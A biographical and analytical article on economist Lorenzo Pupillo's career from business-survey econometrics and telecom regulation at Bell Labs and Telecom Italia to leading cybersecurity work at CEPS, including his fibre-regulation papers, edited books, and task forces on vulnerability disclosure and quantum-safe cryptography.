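# Lorenzo Pupillo: from telecommunications economist to head of cybersecurity at CEPS

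## Who Lorenzo Pupillo is, and his training as an economist

Lorenzo Pupillo is an Italian economist who works on telecommunications and cybersecurity policy. He is Associate Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), an independent policy research institute in Brussels, and head of its cybersecurity programme, the Cybersecurity@CEPS Initiative. CEPS (2025) listed him as head of the initiative on the agenda of its November 2025 cybersecurity summit. A month later CEPS published Pupillo and Polito (2025), *Investing in cybersecurity for a secure and resilient digital future*, a report on where spending on digital security brings the best return. His work there includes artificial intelligence, but his title does not cover the institute's AI research as a whole.

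Lorenzo Pupillo came to cybersecurity late, after working for telephone companies for most of his career. Before joining them, he was an econometrician, someone who fits statistical models to economic data.

| Years | Position or qualification |
|---|---|
| 1972–1976 | Degrees in mathematics, statistics and computer science, University of Rome |
| 1981–1982 | MBA, Istituto Adriano Olivetti, Ancona |
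| 1982–1987 | Economist and econometrician at a public research institute, Rome |
| 1984–1985 | Visiting research fellow in economics, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1985–1989 | Research fellow, Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1985–1990 | PhD, University of Pennsylvania |
| 1990–1992 | Member of technical staff, AT&T Bell Laboratories, New Jersey |
| 1992–2016 | Telecom Italia, Rome, with a year on secondment to the World Bank |
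| 2004 onwards | Affiliated researcher, Columbia Institute for Tele-Information |
| 2017 onwards | CEPS, Brussels |

Pupillo worked first on strategy and later on public and regulatory affairs at Telecom Italia, Italy's former monopoly telephone company, or "incumbent". The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information (CITI) is a research centre at Columbia Business School in New York, and several of the books he has edited came out of his work with Columbia colleagues. CEPS publishes research on European policy but takes no position of its own. According to the notice printed in Pupillo (2018), *EU Cybersecurity and the Paradox of Progress*, the views in such a paper are the author's alone.

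### How good the biographical sources are

Most of these dates come only from Pupillo's own CV, *Curriculum vitae Lorenzo Pupillo*. It lists a project starting in January 2023 and a book due that autumn, so it dates from about 2023. Three shorter profiles, each titled *Lorenzo Pupillo*, agree with the CV on his main posts. They come from CEPS, Columbia Business School and a 2014 Internet Governance Forum speaker page. Institutions usually get such texts from the person concerned, so their agreement adds little evidence.

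There is better evidence for Pupillo's doctorate. The German economist Klaus F. Zimmermann, who was a visiting associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania in 1987, names Pupillo among the doctoral students of Marc Nerlove with whom he wrote papers there (Zimmermann 2025, *Analysis of Business Surveys*). Nerlove was a leading econometrician and a winner of the John Bates Clark Medal, the main American prize for economists under 40.

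Some dates in Pupillo's CV are inconsistent. He lists a post in Telecom Italia's training division from September 2003 to September 2004, which overlaps almost completely with his year at the World Bank, and he lists no post between June 2000 and September 2003. A mistyped year would explain both the overlap and the gap. He also dates a volume containing one of his papers to 1991, but the date is 1992 in the library record for Kräger and Zimmermann (1992), *Export Activity and Strategic Trade Policy*, which is almost certainly the same book.

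Sources also differ on how many books he has published. Key4biz's *WHO IS WHO*, an Italian profile from his Telecom Italia years, lists three. CEPS credits him with four, and Pupillo lists five published and one forthcoming. The counts probably differ because they were made at different times. According to his CV, he had published three books by 2009 and four by 2013, and the fifth appeared in June 2018, about 17 months after he joined CEPS. All are collections he edited with others.

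### From mathematics to business surveys

Pupillo studied mathematics, statistics and computer science in Rome until 1976. His CV lists nothing for the next five years. After the MBA in Ancona, he started work in 1982 at the public institute in Rome, which he calls ISAE.

That name cannot be right for the period. ISAE took in an older body called ISCO, the institute for short-term economic analysis, in a 1999 merger, according to *Browse by Institution*, a catalogue of economics papers in the Munich Personal RePEc Archive. (ISAE's own forecasting and analysis work passed to the national statistics office on 1 January 2011 (Istat, 2011).) ISCO is the best candidate for his real employer, because it ran Italy's surveys of business conditions, which Martelli describes in *Le Inchieste Congiunturali dell'ISCO*, and Pupillo's early research used Italian data of this kind. This is an inference,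 since the merger involved at least one other body and Pupillo does not mention ISCO in his CV. Nor does he explain how the job ran until 1987 when he had held fellowships in Philadelphia since 1984. He may have been on leave.

At Pennsylvania he joined a research programme that Nerlove had set up with Heinz König of the University of Mannheim. It used a monthly questionnaire in which managers report whether their prices, output and orders have gone up, stayed the same or gone down, and what they expect next. Economists of the time largely dismissed such answers, partly because "up" and "same" can't be subtracted like numbers. The Mannheim team got round this by using the order of the categories. It coded a positive surprise when a manager expected no change and the price rose, and a negative one when the manager expected a rise and the price stayed the same.

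Using this method, Nerlove found that French and German firms predicted "no change" too often. He also found that their price expectations and production plans moved almost independently, although in standard theory firms set the two together. Pupillo helped extend this work to Italy. The 1992 book version of *Relative Export Prices and Firm Size in Imperfect Markets*, by Pupillo and Zimmermann, cites two unpublished Philadelphia papers that Pupillo co-wrote. One, from 1985, dealt with demand expectations, production plans, prices and inventories. The other, from 1987, dealt with how British and Italian industrial firms adjust prices and production.

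### The two papers on Italian exporters

In his first published research, Pupillo examined whether Italian manufacturers charged different prices abroad than at home. The question was part of a debate about whether trade makes an economy more efficient by exposing domestic firms to competition. Older trade theory assumed perfect competition, in which no firm can influence its price. Newer theories dropped that assumption and suggested that growing trade would reduce domestic firms' market power.

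Pupillo and Zimmermann (1991), in *Relative export prices and firm size in imperfect markets*, used a large sample of data on individual Italian firms to study the relative export price, which is the price a firm charges abroad relative to its price at home. They used probit models, which estimate how the probability of a given answer changes with the characteristics of the firm and its industry. Export prices were generally lower than domestic ones. The relative export price was lower for larger firms and in more concentrated markets, where a few firms hold most of the sales. It was higher in industries that exported a larger share of their output.

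The authors concluded that the home and foreign markets were segmented and that firms could charge different prices in each. A firm with some market power makes the most profit by adding a smaller margin where buyers are more sensitive to price. Suppose a machine costs €100 to make, and a 1% price rise loses 3% of sales at home but 5% abroad. The standard formula multiplies cost by e/(e − 1), where e is that percentage loss, and gives a price of €150 at home and €125 abroad. The gap can last only if buyers cannot cheaply ship the machine back to Italy, which is what "segmented" means here. Zimmermann also summarises the result as showing that demand responded more strongly to price abroad.

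In the companion paper, Pupillo and Zimmermann studied how much firms exported, using ordinary regression and Poisson regression, a variant for outcomes that are counts, such as the number of regions a firm sells to. Larger firms exported relatively more and reached more regions. Their export shares also tended to vary less, but that effect was often statistically insignificant. Higher market concentration was associated with lower relative export prices in the price paper, but the companion paper found no clear link between concentration and how much firms exported, so the role of concentration is less settled than the price paper alone would suggest.

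### The turn to telecommunications

Pupillo began advising Italian bodies on telecommunications while still in Philadelphia. In 1986–87 he advised IRI, the state holding company, on economies of scale and natural monopoly in the industry. He then worked for the National Research Council on pricing rules, and in 1989 he ran workshops on tariff policy at a telecommunications school in L'Aquila. He lists the three specialisations of his doctorate as telecommunications economics, industrial organisation and applied econometrics.

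A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Telephone networks were a textbook case, because most of the cost lies in cables and exchanges that a company must install before it can carry any calls. If the company charged only the tiny extra cost of each call, it would never recover that investment. Somebody has to decide how far above that extra cost the price may go, and by 1990 this was a practical question for Pupillo's next employer.

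### Bell Laboratories, 1990–1992

AT&T Bell Laboratories was the research arm of AT&T, the largest long-distance telephone company in the United States. Pupillo joined its technical staff at Murray Hill, New Jersey, while AT&T was competing with rivals such as MCI and Sprint for customers. The only evidence of what he did there is his own account. He lists modelling how customers choose a carrier, designing optional calling plans and price promotions, and working on price cap regulation. He also cites two internal memoranda from December 1991. One was about identifying users of competing carriers from their AT&T call records, presumably because a household that receives many AT&T calls but makes few may be placing its own calls through another carrier. The other set out a model for targeting a weekend price promotion.

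**Discrete choice modelling** deals with decisions between separate options, where a person picks one carrier or another and not a quantity of each. The analyst gives every option i a score V(i), built from things such as price and reputation, and treats everything else that sways the customer as random. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing option i takes the logit form:

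P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)), with the sum running over all the options j.

An invented example shows how it works. Carrier A charges 20 cents a minute and carrier B charges 17. Each cent takes 0.1 off a carrier's score, and A gets a bonus of 0.6 for its familiar name. The scores are −1.4 for A and −1.7 for B, and the formula gives A 57% of customers despite its higher price. If A cuts its price to 18 cents, its score rises to −1.2 and its share to 62%.

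Among 1,000 customers who each talk for one minute, however, the cut lowers A's revenue from about $115 to about $112, because the new customers do not make up for the discount to those who would have stayed anyway. A company in that position would rather offer the discount only to people likely to switch, which is the problem a targeting model addresses.

A well-known weakness of the logit model is that the ratio between the shares of A and B depends only on their two scores, whatever else is on offer. If a third carrier identical to B enters the example, the formula predicts that A and B will each lose about 30% of their customers to it. In reality, the new carrier would take customers mostly from B. Economists have developed more elaborate models to deal with this, which require more computation.

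**Price cap regulation** limits what a company may charge but not its profits. Under the usual rule, "inflation minus X", average prices may rise each year by no more than the inflation rate minus a fixed percentage X, which represents the efficiency gains the regulator expects. Suppose inflation is 4% and X is 3%. A basket of calls that cost $100 last year may cost at most $101 this year. If inflation drops to 2% the year after, the permitted change is −1%, and the company has to lower the price of the basket to $99.99.

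The cap applies to the average, so some prices in the basket can rise by more than the limit. If weekday and weekend calls each bring in half the revenue, a limit of 1% lets the company raise weekday prices by 4% if it lowers weekend prices by 2%.

The argument for the rule is that it gives a company a reason to cut costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, the older American method, the regulator let a company recover its costs plus a fair profit, so the company soon had to pass on any savings and had little reason to look for them. Under a cap, it keeps whatever it saves until the next review. Choosing X is difficult. If the regulator sets it too low, customers pay for excess profits. If X is too high, the company may stop investing or let service deteriorate, which a price cap doesn't prevent. A company that expects the regulator to raise X after a good year also has reason not to cut costs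 as far as it could.

The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, had capped AT&T's long-distance prices in 1989, the year before Pupillo arrived, so he was working on the rule at a company subject to it. In September 1992 he moved to Telecom Italia's strategy division in Rome to run its consumer market and competitor analysis.

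## Telecom Italia and the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information, 1992–2016

Pupillo worked for Telecom Italia for 24 years, and much of what he published in that time grew out of his work there. In 1992 his employer was probably still SIP, the state-controlled telephone operator that merged with four sister companies in 1994 to form Telecom Italia. Pupillo uses the later name for the whole period in his CV.

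### His posts in Rome and Washington

Until 1997 he directed two groups in the strategy division, one studying consumers and the other competitors. He designed market research, managed the company's trial of video on demand and planned a laboratory for testing new services. The competitor group looked at rivals' alliances, costs and regulatory tactics. Many of these rivals had not yet entered the market, because Italy, like most EU countries, did not have to open telephone service to competition until 1998.

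From 1997 to June 2000 he ran the company's e-business strategy. He also worked in its training division, where he designed an executive course on e-business with the London Business School and studied whether Rome could support a technology park. He dates that post to 2003–04, but he more likely held it between 2000 and 2003, a period his CV leaves blank and one that would also suit a course on e-business.

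From November 2003 Telecom Italia lent him to the World Bank in Washington for a year. He reviewed telecommunications policy in the Middle East and North Africa and designed guides for governments on intellectual property, regulation and digital strategy. He also studied "open access" in developing countries, in which a network's owner rents it to any provider on equal terms. A 2026 Columbia Business School profile describes his advisory work for the Bank in the present tense, but he lists no work for it after 2004, so the wording is probably out of date.

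Pupillo spent his last 12 years at Telecom Italia, from November 2004 to December 2016, in public and regulatory affairs. He advised senior managers on cybersecurity, internet and broadband policy, and handled relations with the European Commission, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. One of his projects examined how "functional separation" of Telecom Italia's network would affect the Italian economy. Under functional separation, an incumbent runs its network as a distinct unit that must treat rivals the same way it treats the incumbent's own retail business. According to the Columbia Business School profile, he led the development of the company's public policy positions on internet governance, cybersecurity and next generation networks. During the same years, he published research on those networks.

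### The 1998 paper on the local loop

The OECD's *Alternative local loop technologies* defines the local loop as the part of a telephone network that provides local access. In the mid-1990s Telecom Italia began to rebuild its local loop under the Socrates project, which used fibre and coaxial cable to bring pay television and multimedia services to homes. The company later stopped the project, but by then it had fibre and ducts running past 1.6 million homes in 57 cities.

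In 1997 Pupillo and A. de Fontenay wrote about the American rules for telephone companies that carry video. A year later he and A. Conte published "The Economics of Local Loop Architectures for multimedia services" in *Information Economics and Policy*. Amendola and Pupillo cited that paper in *The Economics of Next Generation Access Networks and Regulatory Governance* (2008) as evidence that economists had known the limits of a single, uniform architecture since the late 1990s.

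An invented example shows where those limits come from. Suppose a new coaxial network costs €200 for every home it passes, whether or not anyone there subscribes, plus €100 for each subscriber. Upgrading the old copper line costs €600, but only for homes that subscribe. Coaxial cable then costs €1,100 per subscriber if 20% of homes sign up, and €350 if 80% do. It is cheaper than copper only when more than 40% of homes subscribe, so a company that picks one technology for the whole country will overspend wherever the other would be cheaper.

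### Why fibre costs more in some places than in others

Giovanni Amendola was Pupillo's colleague at Telecom Italia. In March 2007 the company announced that it would spend about €6.5 billion on a next-generation access network, a fast and largely fibre-based connection to homes. The new network would serve about 65% of lines, while the rest would keep copper all the way from the exchange.

The authors compared four designs, using Telecom Italia's own cost estimates.

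| Design | Where the fibre ends | Top download speed | Investment per line (exchange = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre to the exchange | Local exchange | 20 Mbit/s | 1 |
| Fibre to the cabinet | Street cabinet | 50 Mbit/s | 7–8 |
| Fibre to the building | Building | 100 Mbit/s | 12–13 |
| Fibre to the home | Inside the home | 1 Gbit/s | about 20 |

Most of the extra money goes into the ground. Trenches, ducts, cable and wiring inside buildings make up between 50% and 80% of the cost per customer, depending on population density. A trench costs roughly the same per kilometre however many homes stand beside it, so each home's share falls as density rises. A street cabinet is also a fixed cost, which the operator has to recover from the lines connected to it. Finally, only some of the homes along the route will subscribe, and they have to pay for the whole route. A simple formula captures the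 reasoning:

cost per customer = (c/d + K/n) / s + e

Here c is the cost of a kilometre of trench and cable, d the number of homes per kilometre, K the cost of a cabinet, n the number of homes it serves, s the share of homes that subscribe and e the cost of equipment in each customer's home. In an invented example, c is €50,000, K is €20,000, e is €100 and s is 25%. The network then costs €1,300 per customer on a city street with 200 homes per kilometre and 400 per cabinet, and €21,700 in a village with 10 homes per kilometre and 50 per cabinet.

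Under the same formula, the city operator's cost falls to €800 per customer if it can use existing ducts and halve its digging costs, or to €850 if it wins 40% of homes instead of 25%.

In one of the studies that Amendola and Pupillo reviewed, JPMorgan estimated in 2006 that halving duct and building costs would cut the cost of connecting a customer from €2,500 to €1,500. An operator with a quarter of the market would then recover its investment in 10 years instead of 16, and one with 40% would need only six. The €1,000 saving implies that duct and building costs made up €2,000 of the original €2,500, or 80%, which is the top of the range Amendola and Pupillo give.

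The French regulator, ARCEP, studied Clermont-Ferrand. With access to a citywide network of ducts, a private operator could extend its coverage from 1% to 79% of households, but to only 21% of the city's area. The covered area has about 14 times as many households per square kilometre as the rest of the city.

### The argument for regulating area by area

European regulators define a market, check whether any company has significant power in it, and impose obligations on a company that does. Incumbents mainly had to offer rivals two kinds of access. With **local loop unbundling**, a rival installs its own equipment in the exchange and rents the copper line that runs to the customer. With **bitstream access**, it buys a working broadband connection wholesale and resells it.

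Amendola and Pupillo objected to the first step. EU law required regulators to define geographic markets, but regulators had almost always treated the whole country as one. Amendola and Pupillo thought that extending the old obligations to fibre nationwide would discourage investment. Suppose a network costs 100 to build and will earn either 150 or 70, with equal odds. The average is 110, so the project is worth doing. If the operator knows that the regulator will cap its earnings at 110 in the good case, the average drops to 90 and the operator won't build.

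They also rejected the American approach of leaving fibre unregulated everywhere, because it could be quite wrong for areas with no competing network. They proposed regulating only "enduring economic bottlenecks", a term from the British regulator Ofcom for parts of a network where competition is very unlikely to emerge. Regulators would assess each local exchange and group those with similar levels of competition.

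Where unbundling had produced vigorous competition, the incumbent would no longer have to offer bitstream access. It would also have few or no special duties to open its new fibre network in areas that met any one of these conditions:

- another type of network already competes there
- an independent company rents out fibre to all comers
- a competition ruling has already opened the incumbent's ducts
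- a utility or municipality owns a network that operators could use for fibre

Milan was the authors' main example. Metroweb already rented fibre there to Fastweb, Telecom Italia's main broadband rival in the city, and in May 2007 it agreed to let Telecom Italia use its fibre to reach 70,000 buildings. Sixteen other operators served businesses over their own fibre. Telecom Italia estimated its share of Milan's residential broadband market at well below the 50% that the Italian regulator often cited as a sign of dominance. The authors concluded that regulators would be fully justified in leaving the new networks unregulated in places like this.

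### Employer interest

This conclusion suited Telecom Italia, which would have had fewer duties in its most profitable cities. The authors said that the views were their own, but they took the cost estimates and the Milan market share from their employer. Telecom Italia (2015) later told the European Commission that the existing rules were "clearly outdated" and had failed to create the conditions for investment.

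The proposal also has a weakness more important than who paid the authors. Rivals that rent copper lines can compete only because a regulator makes the incumbent rent them out. Incumbents planned to close many exchanges once fibre reached the cabinets, and the authors themselves reported that this would disrupt the business of rivals with equipment there. Under their proposal, strong competition from rivals using copper lines would be a reason to lift the bitstream obligation just as the copper route was disappearing. The condition about utilities is also weak, since it requires only that a usable network exist, even if nobody ever uses it.

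The best reply is that regulators with no stake in Telecom Italia were reaching similar conclusions. In 2007 Ofcom was already assessing competition exchange by exchange, and the European Commission accepted that obligations could vary within a country. According to Balmer's *Geographic regulation and cooperative investment in next generation broadband networks* (2014), European regulators had by then begun to deregulate by region because competition had changed so much in cities. The authors also addressed access, arguing that rivals with cheap use of ducts could lay their own fibre in dense areas, and that regulators could impose the same sharing duties on every operator where private agreements failed.

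The general case for local regulation therefore holds without Telecom Italia's figures. The case for leaving Milan alone is weaker because it depends partly on the company's estimate of its own market share. Pupillo's 2009 review in the Italian journal *L'Industria* of the evidence on broadband and economic growth calls for similar caution, because his employer also had an interest in that question.

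### The Columbia affiliation and the edited books

The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information (CITI), founded in 1983, studies the economics, management and regulation of communications. Some of its advisory board members come from industry, and it makes all its research public. Columbia Business School's list of CITI's affiliated companies and foundations includes Telecom Italia, AT&T, Deutsche Telekom and many others. The list gives no dates or sums, so it doesn't show whether Telecom Italia funded any of Pupillo's work there.

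Pupillo dates his affiliation with the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information to 2004. He kept his job in Rome, and the visible results of the affiliation are edited books, conferences and committee work. His 2014 Internet Governance Forum profile also lists him on the boards of two journals, including *Communications & Strategies*, which had published the 2008 paper. He was still involved with the institute in 2026, when he was a moderator and respondent in a session on regulatory institutions at *Into the Next Digital Generation*, a conference marking its 43 years.

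His first edited book, *Cyber Policy and Economics in an Internet Age* (2002), co-edited with the economist William Lehr, came before the affiliation. The two also edited *Internet Policy and Economics* (2009). He and Eli Noam, CITI's director, edited *Peer-to-Peer Video* (2008), on networks in which users' computers pass files directly to one another. Noam, Pupillo and Johann Kranz edited *Broadband Networks, Smart Grid, and Climate Change* (2013).

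Pupillo's own chapters often drew on his other work. In the 2009 book he wrote about intellectual property and developing countries, the subject of one of his World Bank guides. For the 2013 book he co-wrote a chapter on smart energy meters. At Telecom Italia he had coordinated the policy side of E-Cube, a smart metering project, according to Key4biz.

### Digitized Labor

The book he edited with Noam and Leonard Waverman, *Digitized Labor* (2018), also began while he was at Telecom Italia, where one of his projects was the effect of the internet on employment. In June 2015 he organised a conference on the subject at Columbia. Its programme, the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's *The Impact of the Internet on Employment* (2015), gives his affiliation as "Telecom Italia and CITI". Several of the speakers later wrote chapters for the book. It appeared after he had left Telecom Italia,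 but three of the company's employees contributed a chapter on its training and flexible working schemes, and an AT&T employee wrote another.

All the book's empirical chapters show the internet creating jobs, but Pupillo, Noam and Waverman (2018) wrote in the *Introduction* that it was unclear whether these outnumbered the jobs it destroyed. Vincenzo Spiezia, an OECD economist, studied 19 countries from the early 1990s to 2012. He found that cheaper computing reduced the labour needed per unit of output but raised output in the same proportion, so total employment was unchanged in the long run. Temporary effects took about 20 years to fade in most countries.

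Other chapters cover who gains and who loses. In Europe, workers in routine jobs, including skilled workers, were more likely to become unemployed. Broadband created jobs in some industries and cities, but in tourism and rural areas companies also used it to replace workers. Noam argued that the people who got the new jobs were not those who had lost the old ones. The editors took Spiezia's result as support for the view that job losses are a short-term problem, but also pointed out that 20 years is a generation for the people affected. They called for retraining and help for displaced workers, partly because they feared that a backlash would slow the technology.

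The book deals mainly with computers and networks, and evidence on AI has appeared since. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

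### The unpublished book on internet governance

None of the five published books has cybersecurity in its title. Pupillo came to that subject through his advisory work at Telecom Italia, and to internet governance partly through a 2013 article in the company's technical journal. He and Noam planned a sixth book, *Global Internet Governance in Transition*, which Pupillo listed as due in autumn 2023. It was to include a chapter he wrote with Carolina Polito on "multistakeholderism", the practice of having governments, companies, technical experts and civil society settle internet policy together. The book had apparently not appeared by December 2026.

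## Head of cybersecurity at CEPS since 2017

Pupillo joined CEPS in January 2017, the month after he left Telecom Italia, and began with subjects he had already handled for the company. In March he chaired a seminar on whether the world needed a "digital Geneva Convention", Microsoft's idea for rules to stop states from attacking technology companies and critical infrastructure. In May he and his Columbia colleagues ran an online conference on encryption, and in October he held a seminar on the same subject in Brussels. Encryption protects ordinary users but can also hide evidence from the police, and CEPS asked, among other things, whether it defeats investigators or only slows them down.

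Pupillo has organised a yearly cybersecurity summit in Brussels since 2018. CEPS names him as host of the 2025 edition, held on 2 December. He also lists teaching posts in digital policy at Urbino and at Luiss in Rome, and in the economics of cybersecurity at Institut Mines-Télécom in Paris.

### How a CEPS task force works

He does much of his work at CEPS through task forces, temporary groups of companies, officials, academics and civil society bodies that meet a few times and produce a report. He has coordinated five, one each on software flaws (2017–18), EU cyber defence (2018) and artificial intelligence (2019–21), and two on quantum technology (2023 and 2025).

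*Strengthening the EU transition to a quantum-safe world* (Pupillo, Ashworth and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's rules. A chair steers the discussion, and members contribute as independent experts. The rapporteurs, who are CEPS researchers, organise the group, do the research independently and draft the report.

Practice has been looser. Two of the three rapporteurs on software flaws came from outside CEPS, one from the French research agency CNRS and one from the Italian government's digital team. Some members also wrote chapters. In the preface to *Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Varisco, 2018), Pupillo thanks four of them, including a policy manager at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

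Under the rules, a report reflects members' views, but members need not agree on every recommendation, and the rapporteurs should mark any that caused significant dissent. According to the reports' disclaimers, the views in 2018 were those of the authors, and the recommendations in 2025 were not necessarily a common position of the members or their employers. The list of members therefore shows who took part but not whether they agreed.

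Most members pay to take part. The fees below come from CEPS's *Task Force on Software Vulnerability Disclosure in Europe* and *Registration form for Quantum Technologies and Cybersecurity Task Force*.

| Participant | Software flaws, 2017 | Quantum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, not a CEPS member | €2,500 | €5,000 |
| CEPS corporate member | €1,000 | €2,500 |
| CEPS premium corporate member | no separate rate | free |
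| Small or medium-sized company | no separate rate | €600 |
| Academic | €500 | €400 |
| Civil society body | no separate rate | €400 |
| EU official | free | free |

### Do companies shape advice on their own regulation?

Microsoft, SAP, Mozilla, Kaspersky Lab, Cloudflare and Airbus were members of the software task force. Several sold products that disclosure rules would affect, and one of them supplied a drafter. The 2025 quantum task force included Microsoft, Intel, Ericsson and Qualcomm, along with Deloitte, EY and KPMG, which sell advice on the kind of migration the group wanted to speed up.

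Some of the resulting advice is what a supplier would want. In CEPS's *Task Force comments to the NIS Cooperation Group* (2025), addressed to a body through which EU governments coordinate cybersecurity policy, the members warned against "excessive emphasis on certification" and asked policymakers to avoid prescriptive rules that could cause engineering problems. The page with the second request links to a Microsoft blog post on quantum-safe security. The link suggests where some of the thinking came from, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft wrote the passage.

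The summits raise the same concern. The agenda, CEPS's *Cybersecurity in geopolitical turmoil* (2025), has a banner for the event's supporters, and speakers from Google and SAP shared the opening session with a senior Commission official. However, their taking part does not show that either company helped pay for the summit.

In CEPS's defence, the membership is mixed and public. The 2018 group included the digital rights organisations Access Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson was on its advisory board. The fees are also modest. At the 2023 rates, the eleven private organisations in the 2025 group would have paid at most €55,000 between them, excluding any annual CEPS membership fees. The members also asked for more than lighter rules. In the same 2025 comments, they suggested making suppliers list the cryptography in their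 products and complained that the EU plan set no consequences for missing its deadlines.

Readers can see from the published names who had an interest, but not who argued for what. The balance of members also varies, and the 2025 group had only one civil society organisation. Its paying members had a direct stake in its advice on certification, so that advice deserves more caution than, say, its advice on protecting data.

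### The 2018 argument about market failure

In "EU Cybersecurity and the Paradox of Progress", published in February 2018, Pupillo argued that digital technology makes society more efficient and more fragile at the same time. Attackers can keep trying until they get in, while companies have too little incentive to invest in defence. His main example was the disclosure of data breaches, and the argument runs as follows:

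1. A company that discloses a breach bears a significant cost, such as lost customers.
2. The benefits go to everyone, because others learn how to protect themselves. CEPS adds that they arrive slowly and help competitors too.
3. A company weighs only its own costs and benefits. Pupillo leaves this premise unstated, but the argument needs it.
4. Companies therefore disclose less than would be best for society, which is a market failure.
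5. Legal liability and insurance could give them better incentives.

In an example with invented numbers, ten companies use the same software, and attackers break into one of them. Disclosure would cost that company €2 million and bring it €0.2 million worth of help, a net loss of €1.8 million. Each of the other nine has a 10% chance of losing €5 million to the same attack, which a warning would prevent, so the warning is worth €0.5 million to each and €4.5 million in total. The company keeps quiet to avoid its own loss, although disclosure would bring society a net gain of €2.7 million.

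If a company caught hiding a breach had to pay the €4.5 million, and getting caught had no other cost, disclosure would be cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeded 40%. Insurance could also make disclosure worthwhile. The insurer would need to cover at least four of the other nine companies, because a warning would then save it €2 million or more, enough to make up the first company's loss.

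Liability can make companies more secretive. If a company must also pay for the harm caused by its poor security, disclosing a breach gives evidence to the people suing it. Suppose it owes its customers €3 million whenever a breach becomes known. Disclosure now costs €4.8 million, and the chance of getting caught has to exceed 64% before disclosing the breach costs less, on average, than hiding it.

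The law can avoid this by penalising concealment more heavily than the breach itself, or by letting companies report in confidence to an authority that warns others. Pupillo's diagnosis is plausible, but the remedy depends on details like these, which he left open. He wrote only that it would be helpful to discuss liability and insurance, and he gave no estimates of the costs or benefits of disclosure.

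### The task force on software flaws

In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit more than 400,000 computers in over 150 countries. It used a flaw in Microsoft software that the US National Security Agency had discovered and a group of hackers had leaked. Pupillo held a workshop on such flaws in June, and the task force first met in September under Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament.

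Someone who finds a flaw can publish everything at once, which helps attackers before a fix exists, or tell nobody, which leaves users exposed to the next person who finds it. The task force recommended a middle course, **coordinated vulnerability disclosure**:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor or, if necessary, to a coordinator such as a national incident response team.
2. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is.
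3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, and the finder can confirm that it works.
4. They publish the flaw and the fix.
5. Users install the fix.

The main obstacle was criminal law. Looking for flaws often means entering a system without permission, and in Belgium and Germany this could be a crime even if the researcher had not broken through any security measure. Dutch prosecutors had dealt with this problem by considering whether the researcher had ethical motives, whether they reported the flaw, and whether they did more than necessary, for example by copying sensitive data.

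Other countries could not simply copy this policy, because it relied on features of Dutch law, including prosecutors' freedom to decide which cases to bring. A researcher in Belgium who tested a Dutch system might be safe from prosecution in the Netherlands but still face charges at home. According to Schaake, only two EU countries had a disclosure policy in 2018, and 13 were considering one.

The task force asked the EU to amend its 2013 cybercrime directive to protect researchers. Since that could take years, it advised governments to change their own laws in the meantime, using the Dutch framework as a model. It also wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to run a portal where people could report flaws anonymously.

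### Flaws that governments keep secret

Governments also find or buy flaws, and they may want to keep them secret. An unpatched flaw in a phone can let the police into a suspect's device, but criminals who discover it can attack everyone else with the same model. Pupillo and colleagues used the United States as their reference because only its procedure for reviewing such flaws was publicly documented in detail. Under the procedure's 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a flaw that is not publicly known must submit it for review. If the agencies concerned cannot agree, a board decides, by vote if necessary. The board includes the commerce and treasury departments as well as the intelligence agencies. At least once a year, officials reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret.

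The task force wanted every EU country to adopt a stricter version. Governments would normally tell the vendor at once, and would review any delay at least every six months. The procedure would have a basis in law, independent oversight and a secretariat in a civilian agency.

The task force also wanted to ban non-disclosure agreements with the contractors who sell flaws. This would only partly close a known gap in the review process, because an agency that buys access without learning the method would still have nothing to submit. In 2016 the FBI hired a company to break into the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone and did not submit the flaw for review, saying it did not know enough about how the flaw worked.

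Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Reports go to a national incident response team and, except in unusual circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. From December 2027, manufacturers will also need their own coordinated disclosure policy.

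The NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, requires each country to name a team that mediates between people who find security flaws and vendors. Neither law makes governments review the flaws their own agencies hold, and national law still largely determines researchers' criminal liability.

### The studies behind NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

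Pupillo lists himself as "task leader" on three studies for the European Commission:

| Subject of the study | Dates |
|---|---|
| Revision of the first NIS Directive, which led to NIS2 | April–November 2020 |
| The need for cybersecurity requirements for digital products | October 2020–May 2021 |
| Preparation of the Cyber Resilience Act | February–December 2022 |

His CV is the only evidence for this role, and a task leader usually runs only one part of a study. He also lists a 2021 project for ENISA on disclosure policies, which matches the subject of ENISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies in the EU* (2022).

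The dates alone don't show whether this work changed the law. The Commission proposed NIS2 in December 2020, just after the first study ended, so the study could have influenced it. But the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, three months before the end of the study that was supposed to prepare it. Proving influence would require more specific evidence, such as a provision traceable only to one of his recommendations.

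Both laws now promote coordinated disclosure, as the software task force had wanted, but this resemblance is not enough to show its influence. The Dutch had a policy by 2013, and the Commission endorsed the idea in September 2017, the month the task force first met. Mozilla's *A step forward for government vulnerability disclosure in Europe* (2018) welcomed the report as well timed for the debate on another law, the Cybersecurity Act. Lucie Krahulcova of Access Now, also a member, was less hopeful, telling CyberScoop that the Commission had "brushed us off" on disclosure.

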